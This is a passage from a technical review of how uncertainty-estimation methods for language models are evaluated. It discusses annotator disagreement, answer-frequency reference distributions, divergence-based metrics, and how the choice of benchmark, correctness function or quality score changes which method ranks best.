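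Disagreement among annotators also makes accuracy a weaker measure of expertise. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. In the 60–40 example, a new annotator from the same population would match the majority label 60% of the time, and a coin flip would match it 50% of the time. At 51–49, the difference would be only one percentage point, even if the new annotator were a careful expert.

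All of this work concerns labels. To apply it to a model that writes free-form answers, a researcher has to sample many answers and group those with the same meaning, and errors in either step add to the measured distance.

### Dermatologists who rank their diagnoses

Experts often disagree with each other and express doubt within their own opinions. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) uses a dataset in which several dermatologists look at photographs of a skin problem and each lists the conditions it might be, in order of likelihood, with ties allowed. The model has to choose from 419 conditions.

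The usual way to combine the lists is to give a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and 1/3 for each third place, then divide its points by the total for all conditions. In one published case with six dermatologists, the main candidates are hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a skin cancer. If tied conditions share a place, hemangioma gets 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.50 points and melanoma gets 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 3.33. An ordinary evaluation would use "hemangioma" as the reference answer, although one dermatologist listed only melanoma.

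The points give one distribution over conditions, but another six dermatologists could easily have put melanoma first. To account for this uncertainty, Stutz and colleagues generate 1,000 distributions compatible with the lists, using two statistical models. One treats each list as a series of draws, without repeats, from an unknown distribution. The other generates random distributions around the one from the points. Both have a reliability setting, and the more the researcher trusts the dermatologists, the closer together the 1,000 distributions are.

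Standard top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference condition is among the classifier's three most probable conditions. The adjusted version takes the most probable condition in each of the 1,000 distributions as the reference, repeats the check, and averages the results. In the published case, one classifier lists hemangioma but not melanoma, and another lists both. Both would be right if the reference were hemangioma. The adjusted accuracy is 0.70 for the first classifier and 1.00 for the second under the model of successive draws, and 0.52 and 0.99 under the model based on points.

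The same distributions show how certain the reference is. Annotation certainty is the share of the 1,000 distributions in which the same condition is most probable, and it was well below 1 for at least a quarter of the cases. Sorting the conditions into low, medium and high risk made the reference more certain on average, but many cases remained uncertain.

The overall results varied less than the single case suggests. At a medium reliability setting, adjusted accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable of the 1,000 sets of distributions. Standard accuracy was usually too high, and the gap between the two measures grew as Stutz and colleagues put less trust in the dermatologists. They call the overestimate severe, but its size depends on the reliability setting, and they say the right value for that setting is generally unclear.

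Set accuracy, a stricter test, had a larger effect. It counts a prediction as correct only if the model's two or three most probable conditions match those in the sampled distribution. Scores were much lower, and the order of the four classifiers changed. A poor second or third suggestion could worry a patient needlessly, though whether that matters as much as a missed first diagnosis depends on how the system presents its results.

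Adjusted accuracy mainly reflects uncertainty about which answer is most probable, and this uncertainty can be small even when people strongly disagree. If 60 of 100 annotators choose A and 40 choose B, a simple statistical model with a uniform prior gives a probability of about 98% that A is the more popular label. If three of five choose A, the probability is only about 66%. A classifier that answers A would have an adjusted accuracy of about 0.98 in the first case and 0.66 in the second, although 60% of annotators chose A in both. With enough annotators, the metric becomes ordinary accuracy against the majority label. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend set accuracy when the case itself is ambiguous. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the least certain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes.

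### Sources that contradict each other

An answer distribution is harder to justify when written sources conflict, because the researcher has to decide how much weight each source deserves. Seven websites that give 1958 as a birth year may have copied it from one encyclopedia, and a single parish register may be better evidence than all of them.

Scoring a model on how closely it matches the target distribution can also penalise it for having better evidence than the researcher. Suppose the target gives 1958 a probability of 0.7 and 1959 a probability of 0.3. A model that has learned from the register that the correct year is 1959 gives that year a probability of 0.95, so its total variation distance from the target is 0.65. A model that has learned only from the websites and repeats their split has a distance of 0. Stutz and colleagues' approach is more suitable here because it scores the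 answer under each possible reference. "1959" would get an expected accuracy of 0.3, but the researcher would also see that its true accuracy is either 0 or 1 and could look for better evidence.

Better evidence wouldn't resolve some conflicts. NCQA includes the contested question of whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, and the answer depends partly on what "dark" means and which societies count. For such questions, the probabilities would describe how informed people divide, much as they do for offensive comments, so penalising a one-sided answer makes more sense than it does for a question about a birth year.

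### Epistemic uncertainty as a distance

An answer distribution also makes it possible to test uncertainty scores against epistemic uncertainty instead of correctness. Tomov and colleagues write *p\** for the reference distribution over answers and *p* for the model's. They divide the total uncertainty, which is the cross-entropy between the two, into two parts:

CE(*p\**, *p*) = H(*p\**) + KL(*p\** ‖ *p*)

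The first part is the entropy of the reference distribution. It represents aleatoric uncertainty and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which represents epistemic uncertainty:

KL(*p\** ‖ *p*) = Σ *p\**(y) log(*p\**(y) / *p*(y)), over all answers *y*

It is 0 when the model's distribution matches the reference and grows when the model gives too little probability to answers that are likely under the reference. Unlike the classical definition, it needs no set of alternative models, but it does need a reference distribution.

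#### When a question has one right answer

If only one answer is correct, the reference gives it a probability of 1, so aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and the divergence reduces to −log *p*(correct answer). High entropy then guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. For example, a model that answers the Marie Curie question with Poland 80% of the time and France 20% of the time has an entropy of 0.50. With only two possible answers, an entropy this high means that neither can have a probability above 0.8, so the divergence is at least −log 0.8 = 0.22. It would be 1.61 if France were correct.

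Low entropy is only probable evidence of low epistemic uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong. But a model that was often confidently wrong would have a high average loss, where the loss on a question is −log *p*(correct answer). Suppose the average loss is 0.3, and half of the model's answer distributions have an entropy below 0.056, which means the top answer has a probability of at least 0.99. A confident mistake then has a loss of at least −log 0.01 = 4.61, so at most 0.3 / (4.61 × 0.5), or 13%, of the confident answers can be wrong. This limit is much less useful if the model is rarely confident or often wrong.

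Ensembles have a similar justification. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the models' average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual models. This difference can't exceed the entropy of the average distribution, so that entropy must be high when the models disagree strongly. If the question has only one right answer, high entropy in the average distribution implies high epistemic uncertainty.

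#### When the number of right answers is unknown

The argument fails once the reference distribution can take any form. Suppose a model names Elsa with a probability of 0.9 and Anna with 0.1 when asked for a princess from a film. Its entropy is 0.33 whatever the correct distribution is, but the divergence is not:

| Reference distribution | Model entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa 0.9, Anna 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |
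| Elsa 0.67, Anna 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Elsa 0.1, Anna 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.76 |
| Anna 1 | 0.33 | 2.30 |

Tomov and colleagues prove that, for any model distribution, a score computed only from that distribution can't show how far the model is from the reference distribution. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and at least log *K* if only the model's least probable answer is correct, where *K* is the number of possible answers. Semantic entropy, like any other score calculated from the model's answer probabilities, is the same in both cases.

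High disagreement in an ensemble also no longer guarantees a large divergence from the reference distribution. If one model always answers "Elsa" and another always answers "Anna", the measured epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of 0.69. But their average gives each name a probability of 0.5, and if the reference distribution does too, the divergence is 0. The example is a little unfair to the ensemble score, because each model on its own is far from the reference, and their disagreement correctly reflects that.

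Aleatoric uncertainty causes the failure only when the number of answers a question should have is unknown in advance, as it is for a real system. If a researcher knew that every question had several equally probable answers, entropy would still be informative, but its meaning would be reversed, with low entropy a sign of ignorance.

### How MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* get their probabilities

To test this on real models, Tomov and colleagues added answer probabilities to questions from MAQA and AmbigQA, creating the datasets MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They set each answer's probability to its share of the relevant passages in English Wikipedia, which they use as a substitute for language models' training data.

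For each question, they did the following:

1. GPT-4.1 mini reworded the question to ask for exactly one answer, for example by changing "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" to "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
2. The same model picked a keyword, such as the subject of the question.
3. A search through about 65 million short passages found those that contained both the keyword and a given answer.
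4. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, checked whether each passage really supported the fact, for up to 1,000 passages per answer.
5. The researchers divided the count for each answer by the total for all answers, after discarding questions for which any answer had a count of zero.

For the fire triangle, there were 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the three answers have similar probabilities and the entropy is 1.1. For the princesses in *Frozen*, there were 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 and an entropy of 0.63.

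MAQA\* has 468 questions with an average entropy of 1.11, and AmbigQA\* has 2,553 with an average entropy of 0.64. The rewording changes what AmbigQA tests, because either name correctly answers a question that asks for "one princess". Such a question is more like a multi-answer question than a question with an unclear meaning.

Tomov and colleagues repeated the counts with two much larger collections of text, RedPajama and The Pile. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting distributions averaged between 0.05 and 0.10, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (the maximum). The frequencies are therefore reasonably stable across collections.

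To estimate each model's own distribution, they sampled 30 answers and grouped them as semantic entropy does. As printed, the formula for a group's probability counts frequent answers twice, because they appear more often among the samples and each appearance also has a higher probability. If a model used a single wording for each name and matched the reference exactly, with 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna, the formula would give about 0.80 and 0.20, and the measured divergence would be 0.05 instead of 0. The error is small in this example, but it makes models look more certain than they are.

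### How well the scores follow the divergence

The test measures the concordance between each uncertainty score and the divergence, where 0.5 is chance. Tomov and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, each before and after training to follow instructions. These are the lowest and highest results among the six models (for the ensemble, among its two versions):

| Method | TriviaQA, one answer | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
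|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Highest sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR, which weights answers by similarity | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble of the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

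Iterative prompting adds a possible answer to the prompt and checks whether the model changes its answer. It was designed for questions with several answers and assumes that a model with the relevant knowledge is harder to mislead. However, it did little better than the other methods.

Every method did much worse on MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* than the best methods did on TriviaQA. Tomov and colleagues describe the results as "close to random", which is fair for most of the MAQA\* results but too strong for AmbigQA\*. With 2,553 questions, a concordance of 0.66 is far above what chance would produce. Tomov and colleagues attribute the higher values to questions on which one answer has nearly all of the probability. These are almost single-answer questions, for which entropy is informative.

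Tomov and colleagues' claim that hidden states contain no signal beyond the answer distribution also goes further than the data. On MAQA\*, even the simpler linear version of the hidden-state method did better than semantic entropy for all six models, for example by 0.62 to 0.55 for Gemma 3 12B. It was also trained on only about 300 questions in each round of testing. A larger training set might reveal more signal or confirm that there is little.

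On MAQA\*, semantic entropy predicted errors less well in larger models. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.69 to 0.52, while on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often doesn't have the answers and guesses widely, so its high entropy does indicate ignorance. The larger versions matched the reference distributions better on average, and their remaining entropy had little connection with their remaining errors. If this trend continues, entropy on multi-answer questions will be least informative for the models people most want to use.

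Finally, Tomov and colleagues checked how much their results depend on treating the passage counts as exact. Some answers have only a few passages, so they added one imaginary passage to each count and averaged over the distributions compatible with the new counts. A question with counts of 3 and 1 would have average probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. For Gemma 3 12B, the concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA\* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA\*. They take this as support for their findings, since the methods look even worse. But a modest change to the reference also removes most of the advantage over chance on AmbigQA\*.

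### Does a model have to match the frequencies?

The divergence counts a model as uncertain if its answers don't occur in the same proportions as in Wikipedia. Someone who asks for one princess from *Frozen* has no obvious use for those proportions. To see how much they matter, let *m* be the total probability that a model gives to correct answers. The divergence then splits exactly into two parts:

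KL(*p\** ‖ *p*) = −log *m* + KL(*p\** ‖ *p* restricted to correct answers)

The first part measures how much probability the model wastes on wrong answers. The second compares the frequencies of the correct answers after removing the wrong ones. Three models show how differently the two parts can behave when the reference is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna:

| Model's answers | From wrong answers | From frequencies | Divergence |
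|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa 0.50, Anna 0.50 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Elsa 0.99, Anna 0.01 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Elsa 0.34, Anna 0.16, Moana 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

Moana is from another film, so the last model is wrong half the time. Yet it has a lower divergence than the model that nearly always answers "Elsa" and is never wrong. Most users would prefer the model that is never wrong.

One valid answer can appear in text more often than another without being better, which is a strong reason to treat all valid answers as equally good. Wikipedia has more passages about Elsa because she is the more prominent character, not because "Elsa" is a better answer. In medicine, a drug may appear often because it has been on the market for decades, and a model that recommends it less often than old texts mention it may be giving better advice. Language models also learn which words tend to follow a question,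 which isn't quite the same as learning how often facts appear, because people who answer the question may choose differently from people who write encyclopedia articles.

The issue is more pressing for instruction-trained models, which Tomov and colleagues found gave the same answer every time to most questions, even those with several correct answers. The average divergence rose, and they call this behavior undesirable because the models no longer represent a meaningful distribution. But if the single answer is correct, a user loses nothing. The size of the penalty also depends on an arbitrary constant. Because the divergence is infinite when the model assigns a correct answer zero probability, they assign a probability of 0.01 to any answer missing from the samples. With 0.001, the divergence of the model that nearly always answers "Elsa" would rise from 0.89 to about 1.65.

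The best argument for using text frequencies as the reference rests on the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. An ideal model with unlimited training text would reproduce the distribution of that text. On this view, any remaining distance from the distribution shows that a model hasn't fully learned it. Tomov and colleagues cite evidence that models do better on facts that occur often in text and that their answer probabilities correlate with these frequencies. They also argue that human annotators would be a less principled source for the reference, because annotators' judgments may differ from the training data.

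Frequencies can also reveal gaps in a model's knowledge that a list of valid answers doesn't. A model that always says "Elsa" may never have learned that Anna is a princess too. Tomov and colleagues also use the example "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", for which several drugs are plausible but not equally so. A model that recommended a rarely used drug as often as metformin, a standard first treatment, would be missing something important, although each of its answers might be on the list. But the relevant frequency here is how often doctors have good reason to prescribe each drug, which may differ from how often Wikipedia mentions it.

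Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their training data grows. Their main defence is that the results hold for three text collections and for the adjusted counts. This addresses the concern that the frequencies are inaccurate, but not the objection that there is no reason to expect a model to match them. The definition of epistemic uncertainty is a better answer to that objection for models trained only to predict text, but it is weaker for instruction-trained models, because instruction training is meant to move them away from the distribution of the original text.

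Part of the theory still holds even if all valid answers are equally good. Epistemic uncertainty could then be defined as −log *m*, the part of the divergence that comes from wrong answers. If a model divides its probability equally between two names, its entropy is 0.69 whether one or both are correct, but −log *m* is 0.69 if only one is correct and 0 if both are. High entropy therefore still doesn't guarantee ignorance, but low entropy becomes useful again. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, −log *m* is very small if the answer is valid and very large if it isn't, so a model with a low average −log *m* can't often be confidently wrong. If the target is answer frequencies instead, a confident and correct answer can still count as a large error.

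Tomov and colleagues report only the total divergence, so their results don't show how much of the near-random performance comes from the frequencies. Measuring concordance separately for each part would show this and would need no new samples. If semantic entropy tracked −log *m* well on MAQA\*, the methods would be better at detecting wrong answers than the published numbers suggest.

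## How the choice of target changes which method looks best

Semantic entropy did little better than chance on questions with several valid answers when Tomov and colleagues tested it against answer frequencies. It looks much more useful when the target is correctness. Goloburda and colleagues tested it against correctness on instruction-trained versions of the same three models, also with questions from MAQA. Its PRR was 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.48 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.53 for Qwen-2.5-14B, where 0.5 is halfway between random and perfect rejection.

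That comparison changes the metric as well as the target. Other experiments keep the methods and metric fixed and change only the question type or how answers are marked. The rankings still change, although some of the differences are too small to rank the methods.

### One question in three versions

Goloburda and colleagues started from 592 MAQA questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote each question in three ways, and graduate students checked the rewrites and edited many of them. All three versions passed for 539 of the questions.

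GPT-5 wrote the version with several valid answers by turning a request for a full list into a request for one item, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." It wrote the single-answer version by adding a clue that fits only one item on the list, then removed a key detail from that version to make an underspecified one. For example, a question about an Indo-Aryan language of the Jammu region became "Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India?" Readers can't identify what questions like this refer to, whereas the Harry Potter question has a few sensible readings.

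The three versions share a subject and a source, so comparing them is fairer than comparing separate benchmarks, but they still differ in difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.6% of the single-answer questions correctly and 76.3% of those with several valid answers, while Llama-3.3-70B did better on the single-answer questions, with 88.5% correct compared with 84.6%.

Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 uncertainty methods on these four models and GPT-4.1, all released in 2024 or 2025. Three of the methods are new here:

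- Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages the negative log probability of several sampled answers, without grouping them by meaning.
- Semantic density compares the samples with the answer given, and is high when answers close to it in meaning hold most of the probability.
- CoCoA multiplies a token-based uncertainty score by the answer's average dissimilarity from the samples.

These are some of the PRR values, averaged over the five models:

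| Method | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer, plus underspecified | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| CoCoA with token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
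| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Consistency | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |

### Large changes and small gaps

Stated confidence shows the clearest change. It ranks second of the 16 methods on single-answer questions but last on questions with several valid answers, where it is 0.167 behind the leader. Semantic density falls from first to eleventh. Its PRR drops by 0.252, but it ends up only 0.037 behind semantic entropy because the methods are close together. On questions with several valid answers, the best seven methods are within 0.016 of one another, and on the full mix the best two differ by 0.001.

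Those gaps are too small to rank the methods. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the 539 single-answer questions. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, and PRR has a scale about twice as wide. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise than this because every method ranks the same answers, but they aren't precise enough to detect differences of 0.01.

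Possible labelling errors add to the uncertainty. GPT-5 marked the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of a sample of single-answer responses. If the 2% disagreement rate also held for GPT-4.1's answers, about 11 of their labels would be in doubt, compared with 28 errors in total.

The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Semantic entropy, one answer | Semantic entropy, several valid answers | Best method with several valid answers |
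|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | Monte Carlo sequence entropy, 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | CoCoA with token entropy, 0.504 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | Mean token entropy, 0.568 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | Semantic density, 0.320 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | CoCoA with sequence probability, 0.296 |

Semantic entropy has the highest average across models on questions with several valid answers, but it isn't the best method for any single model. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 account for 88% of its average drop in performance, while for Llama-3.1-8B it improves.

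The two most accurate models may lose the most because they have learned more of the valid answers and so spread their probability more widely, as Wang and colleagues suggested for MACE. They may also more often give correct answers that are missing from the reference lists. GPT-5's 99.3% agreement with the annotator on these questions doesn't rule this out, because GPT-5 and the annotator marked answers against the same lists.

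Stated confidence ranks second on single-answer questions almost entirely because of GPT-4.1, where its PRR was 0.855, compared with 0.605 for the next-best method. Its average over the other four models is 0.550, which would rank it fourteenth. Goloburda and colleagues describe it as still competitive for GPT-4.1 on questions with several valid answers. That is true relative to the other methods, but its PRR fell to 0.295.

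### What the score measures on underspecified questions

A response to an underspecified question counts as correct only if the model asks for clarification, points out the ambiguity or declines to answer. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 19 of the 539 questions and Qwen-2.5-14B for 4. The other three models never did. Goloburda and colleagues say they gave no instruction about ambiguity, but they prompted the models to answer in one sentence and provide only the answer, which discourages asking for clarification.

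GPT-4.1 has 567 responses marked as wrong across the single-answer and underspecified questions, and 539 of these (95%) are to underspecified questions. The correctness label is therefore almost the same as the type of question.

Two hypothetical methods show what PRR rewards here. A method that detects every underspecified question but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones among the single-answer questions would have a PRR of 0.94 for GPT-4.1. A method that detects all 28 factual errors but gives the underspecified questions the same range of scores as right answers would have a PRR of 0.04, although it would be perfect for a user who asks only clear questions. Both values are for a curve that stops at 75% rejected, as in the paper.

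For GPT-4.1, this setting therefore mainly tests ambiguity detection. The real methods had PRRs between 0.22 and 0.43, so their uncertainty scores tend to be higher for underspecified questions than for clear questions that the model answers correctly. This is compatible with the finding that uncertainty is lower on underspecified questions than on factual errors, because uncertainty on underspecified questions can be higher than on correct answers but lower than on factual errors.

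The test depends less on ambiguity detection for weaker models. Qwen-2.5-14B made 190 errors on the single-answer questions, so about a quarter of its wrong responses in this setting are factual errors. An average over the five models therefore combines scores that reflect ambiguity detection and error detection in different proportions.

Adding underspecified questions can raise a method's score. For Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.237 on questions with several valid answers and 0.436 on all three kinds of question combined. Nearly four fifths of the errors in the combined set are responses to underspecified questions. Semantic entropy separates these responses from right answers more easily than it separates right from wrong answers on questions with several valid answers.

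Stated confidence shows the largest reversal within one model. For Llama-3.3-70B, it ranked first of the 16 methods on the mix of single-answer and underspecified questions (0.530) and last on questions with several valid answers (0.076).

### Picking a correctness function to suit a method

The rankings can also change when only the marking changes. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on TriviaQA, SQuAD and CoQA (conversations about short passages). It used models from the Llama-3, Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5 and Falcon Mamba families, all released in 2024, and marked their answers with word-overlap scores and language model judges.

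They counted how often each method was among the best three. As a reference they averaged the results over several judges. They then gave each method the correctness function that suited it best:

| Method | Share of top-three places, average over judges | Share with the most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Sequence probability | 0.375 | 0.688 |
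| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity (sequence probability adjusted for length) | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |

An increase is almost guaranteed because each method gets its own best case, so the size of the increases is more informative. Answer length contains no direct information about what the model has learned, yet with a favourable function it is in the top three as often as length-adjusted semantic entropy is under the reference.

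Some of the disagreement between correctness functions comes from a flaw in widely used software. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and BLEU compares sequences of up to four. The standard implementations return 0 if either text has fewer words than that. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words, so ROUGE-2 would mark "Poland" as wrong even when the reference is also "Poland".

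#### Random errors and systematic errors

Ielanskyi and colleagues distinguish random labelling errors from systematic ones. If each label has the same probability *p* of being wrong, then

observed AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*

With *p* = 0.1, two methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would have measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.66. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same.

The formula assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common. When wrong answers are rare, mislabeling can lower the observed AUROC much more than the formula implies. Suppose a method has a true AUROC of 0.90 on GPT-4.1's 511 right and 28 wrong answers, and 10% of the labels are flipped. The formula gives an observed AUROC of 0.82. But the flips would turn about 51 right answers into apparent errors, twice the number of real errors that keep their label, and the observed AUROC would be about 0.63.

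Systematic errors in the correctness function can change how uncertainty methods rank. Suppose the function marks correct long answers as wrong. Sequence probability tends to be lower for longer answers, so a method based on it assigns those answers high uncertainty and scores higher for detecting errors that don't exist. Santilli and colleagues found this kind of interaction with length in real data.

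#### Averaging over judges

To reduce these problems, Ielanskyi and colleagues compute the AUROC with each of several judges and take the mean. The judges differ in model, prompt and sampling temperature. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many of the gaps between methods. Averaging over four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit.

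Averaging four judges instead of using one always halves the standard deviation when judges are drawn at random with replacement from a fixed pool, as Ielanskyi and colleagues did. The halving doesn't show whether the average over the whole pool is right. Eleven of the 16 judge configurations they list use Llama-3 models, so any bias these models share would remain in the average.

### Tests that don't need a judge

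Ielanskyi and colleagues also replaced the judged label with three other targets. The first is correctness on tasks that a program can check, namely writing code that must pass unit tests and writing text that must satisfy stated constraints. The second is whether a question is unanswerable, as in SQuAD questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer. The third is how damaged the input is. They shuffled a growing share of the words in a passage and tested whether uncertainty rose with it.

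Judges can also do badly when many responses are valid, as in the constrained-text task. A model can satisfy every constraint with a text that has nothing in common with the reference, so judges that compared meanings failed to reproduce the exact ranking of methods. Only the largest judges, with a prompt that presents the reference as an example, gave a ranking that correlated with the exact one.

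To combine the results, Ielanskyi and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each combination of dataset and model is a game between two methods, and the one with the higher score wins. A difference of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. The rankings varied considerably between targets:

- Sequence probability and EigenScore, which measures the spread of sampled answers in the model's internal representations, did well on code.
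- The length of the answer was a very strong signal of shuffled input.
- Adjusting for length helped on shuffled input but hurt in practically every other setting.
- P(True) wasn't outstanding on any target.

The claim about length is doubtful for question answering. In the top-three counts, length-adjusted semantic entropy did much better than the unadjusted version (0.562 compared with 0.125), but perplexity did worse than sequence probability. The conflict may arise because Elo ratings and top-three counts summarise results differently. Elo also ignores the size of a win, so a lead of 0.001 in AUROC counts as much as a lead of 0.1.

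These targets avoid errors in judging answers, but they measure different things. A passage with a few words out of place may still contain a clear answer, so a method that stays confident on it hasn't necessarily failed. Scoring well on shuffled input is therefore weak evidence that a method detects false answers.

### Thirty-one ways to grade a summary

Summaries have no single correct wording, so the choice of quality score can affect the ranking of uncertainty methods more. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 uncertainty methods using 31 quality scores. The summaries came from BART, an older summarisation model, and from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

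The table gives some PRR values for Llama 2 on AESLC, a set of emails whose reference summaries are their subject lines. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from a sample of training examples in the model's internal representation. SummaC checks whether the source supports the summary, and UniEval is a trained model that grades several aspects of quality.

| Quality score | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Mahalanobis distance | P(True) |
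|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| SummaC | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| UniEval, coherence | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.76 |
| UniEval, fluency | −0.05 | −0.38 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5, consistency with the reference | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| GPT-3.5, consistency with the email | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.19 |

P(True) is the best of these methods when quality is measured with SummaC and by far the worst when it is measured with UniEval's coherence score. Sequence probability beats random rejection with 11 of the 31 quality scores and does worse with the other 20. Mahalanobis distance is more stable and beats random rejection with 28 of the 31.

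Some of these reversals are legitimate, because a summary can be fluent without being accurate. The reversal between the last two rows is harder to defend, because the same model grades consistency in both and only the comparison text differs. Sequence probability goes from clearly worse than random to somewhat better than random.

The average of all 31 scores mostly reflects GPT-3.5's judgment, because 20 of them are GPT-3.5 grades from different prompts. He et al. instead recommend using several quality scores that don't correlate with one another.

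Their PRR values aren't directly comparable with those from other benchmarks, because their calculation adds up the risk of the retained responses at each step, whereas the usual one averages quality. Adding up the risk removes the extra weight that averaging gives to the most certain responses. In the earlier six-answer example, methods X and Y would both have a PRR of 0.77, instead of 0.88 and 0.60.

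The paper also used 100 dialogue summaries with human annotations. Some methods ranked differently under automatic scores than under human judgments, and a positive PRR against the human annotations was difficult to achieve with most methods. The paper's introduction says that automatic scores can still find the best uncertainty method, but its list of findings says that they lead to rankings inconsistent with the annotations. With 100 summaries and a single run of each experiment, there isn't enough data to tell which conclusion is right.

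### Question answering, translation and summarisation

In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues ran most of the methods on the same two open models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, so results can be compared across tasks. Neither model had instruction training.

In question answering, the ranking of methods depends on the form of the answer. On CoQA, the best method was to sample several answers, compare their meanings with an entailment model, and average their dissimilarity. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, methods of this kind did much worse than sequence probability, probably because a single letter leaves little variation in meaning to measure. Vashurin and colleagues tested stated confidence on instruction-trained models and GPT-4o mini, and it did worse than the sampling methods on CoQA and TriviaQA but better on MMLU.

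On translation, the best method depends on the quality score. With COMET, simple token-probability methods were best for Mistral and SAR was best for Stable LM. With AlignScore, methods that use an entailment model to compare samples were clearly ahead for both models. AlignScore also checks whether two texts agree in meaning, so part of this advantage may come from its similarity to these methods.

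For news summaries, sampling methods generally did best, and most token-probability methods were close to random or worse. One exception was Conditional PMI, a token-probability method based on how much the source text raises the probability of the summary's words. It was far ahead of every other method with ROUGE-L but not with AlignScore. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from a weakness in ROUGE-L.

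They also grouped the answers from all these tasks by length, with AlignScore as the quality score. These are some of the PRR values:

| Characters in the output | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | SAR | Average dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

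Sequence probability is best for the shortest outputs and worst of these four for the longest. This may be due to the task rather than length, since the shortest outputs are mostly multiple-choice letters and the longest come from other tasks. Comparing short and long answers to the same questions would separate the effect of length from that of task.

The ranking of methods changes again when the target is a single claim in a biography. P(True) was usually no better than random on question answering, but its AUROC was 0.61 on Chinese claims, level with the best method, and 0.64 on Russian ones. Different models wrote these biographies, so the change may come from the model as well as the task.

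### Newer models and reasoning models

The most recent model in these four comparisons is GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and none of the comparisons includes a model trained to reason step by step before answering. Goloburda and colleagues excluded reasoning models because long chains of reasoning create problems that the methods weren't designed for, such as errors that carry over from one step to the next. The weaker error detection of reasoning models on SALT suggests that the existing rankings may not hold for them.

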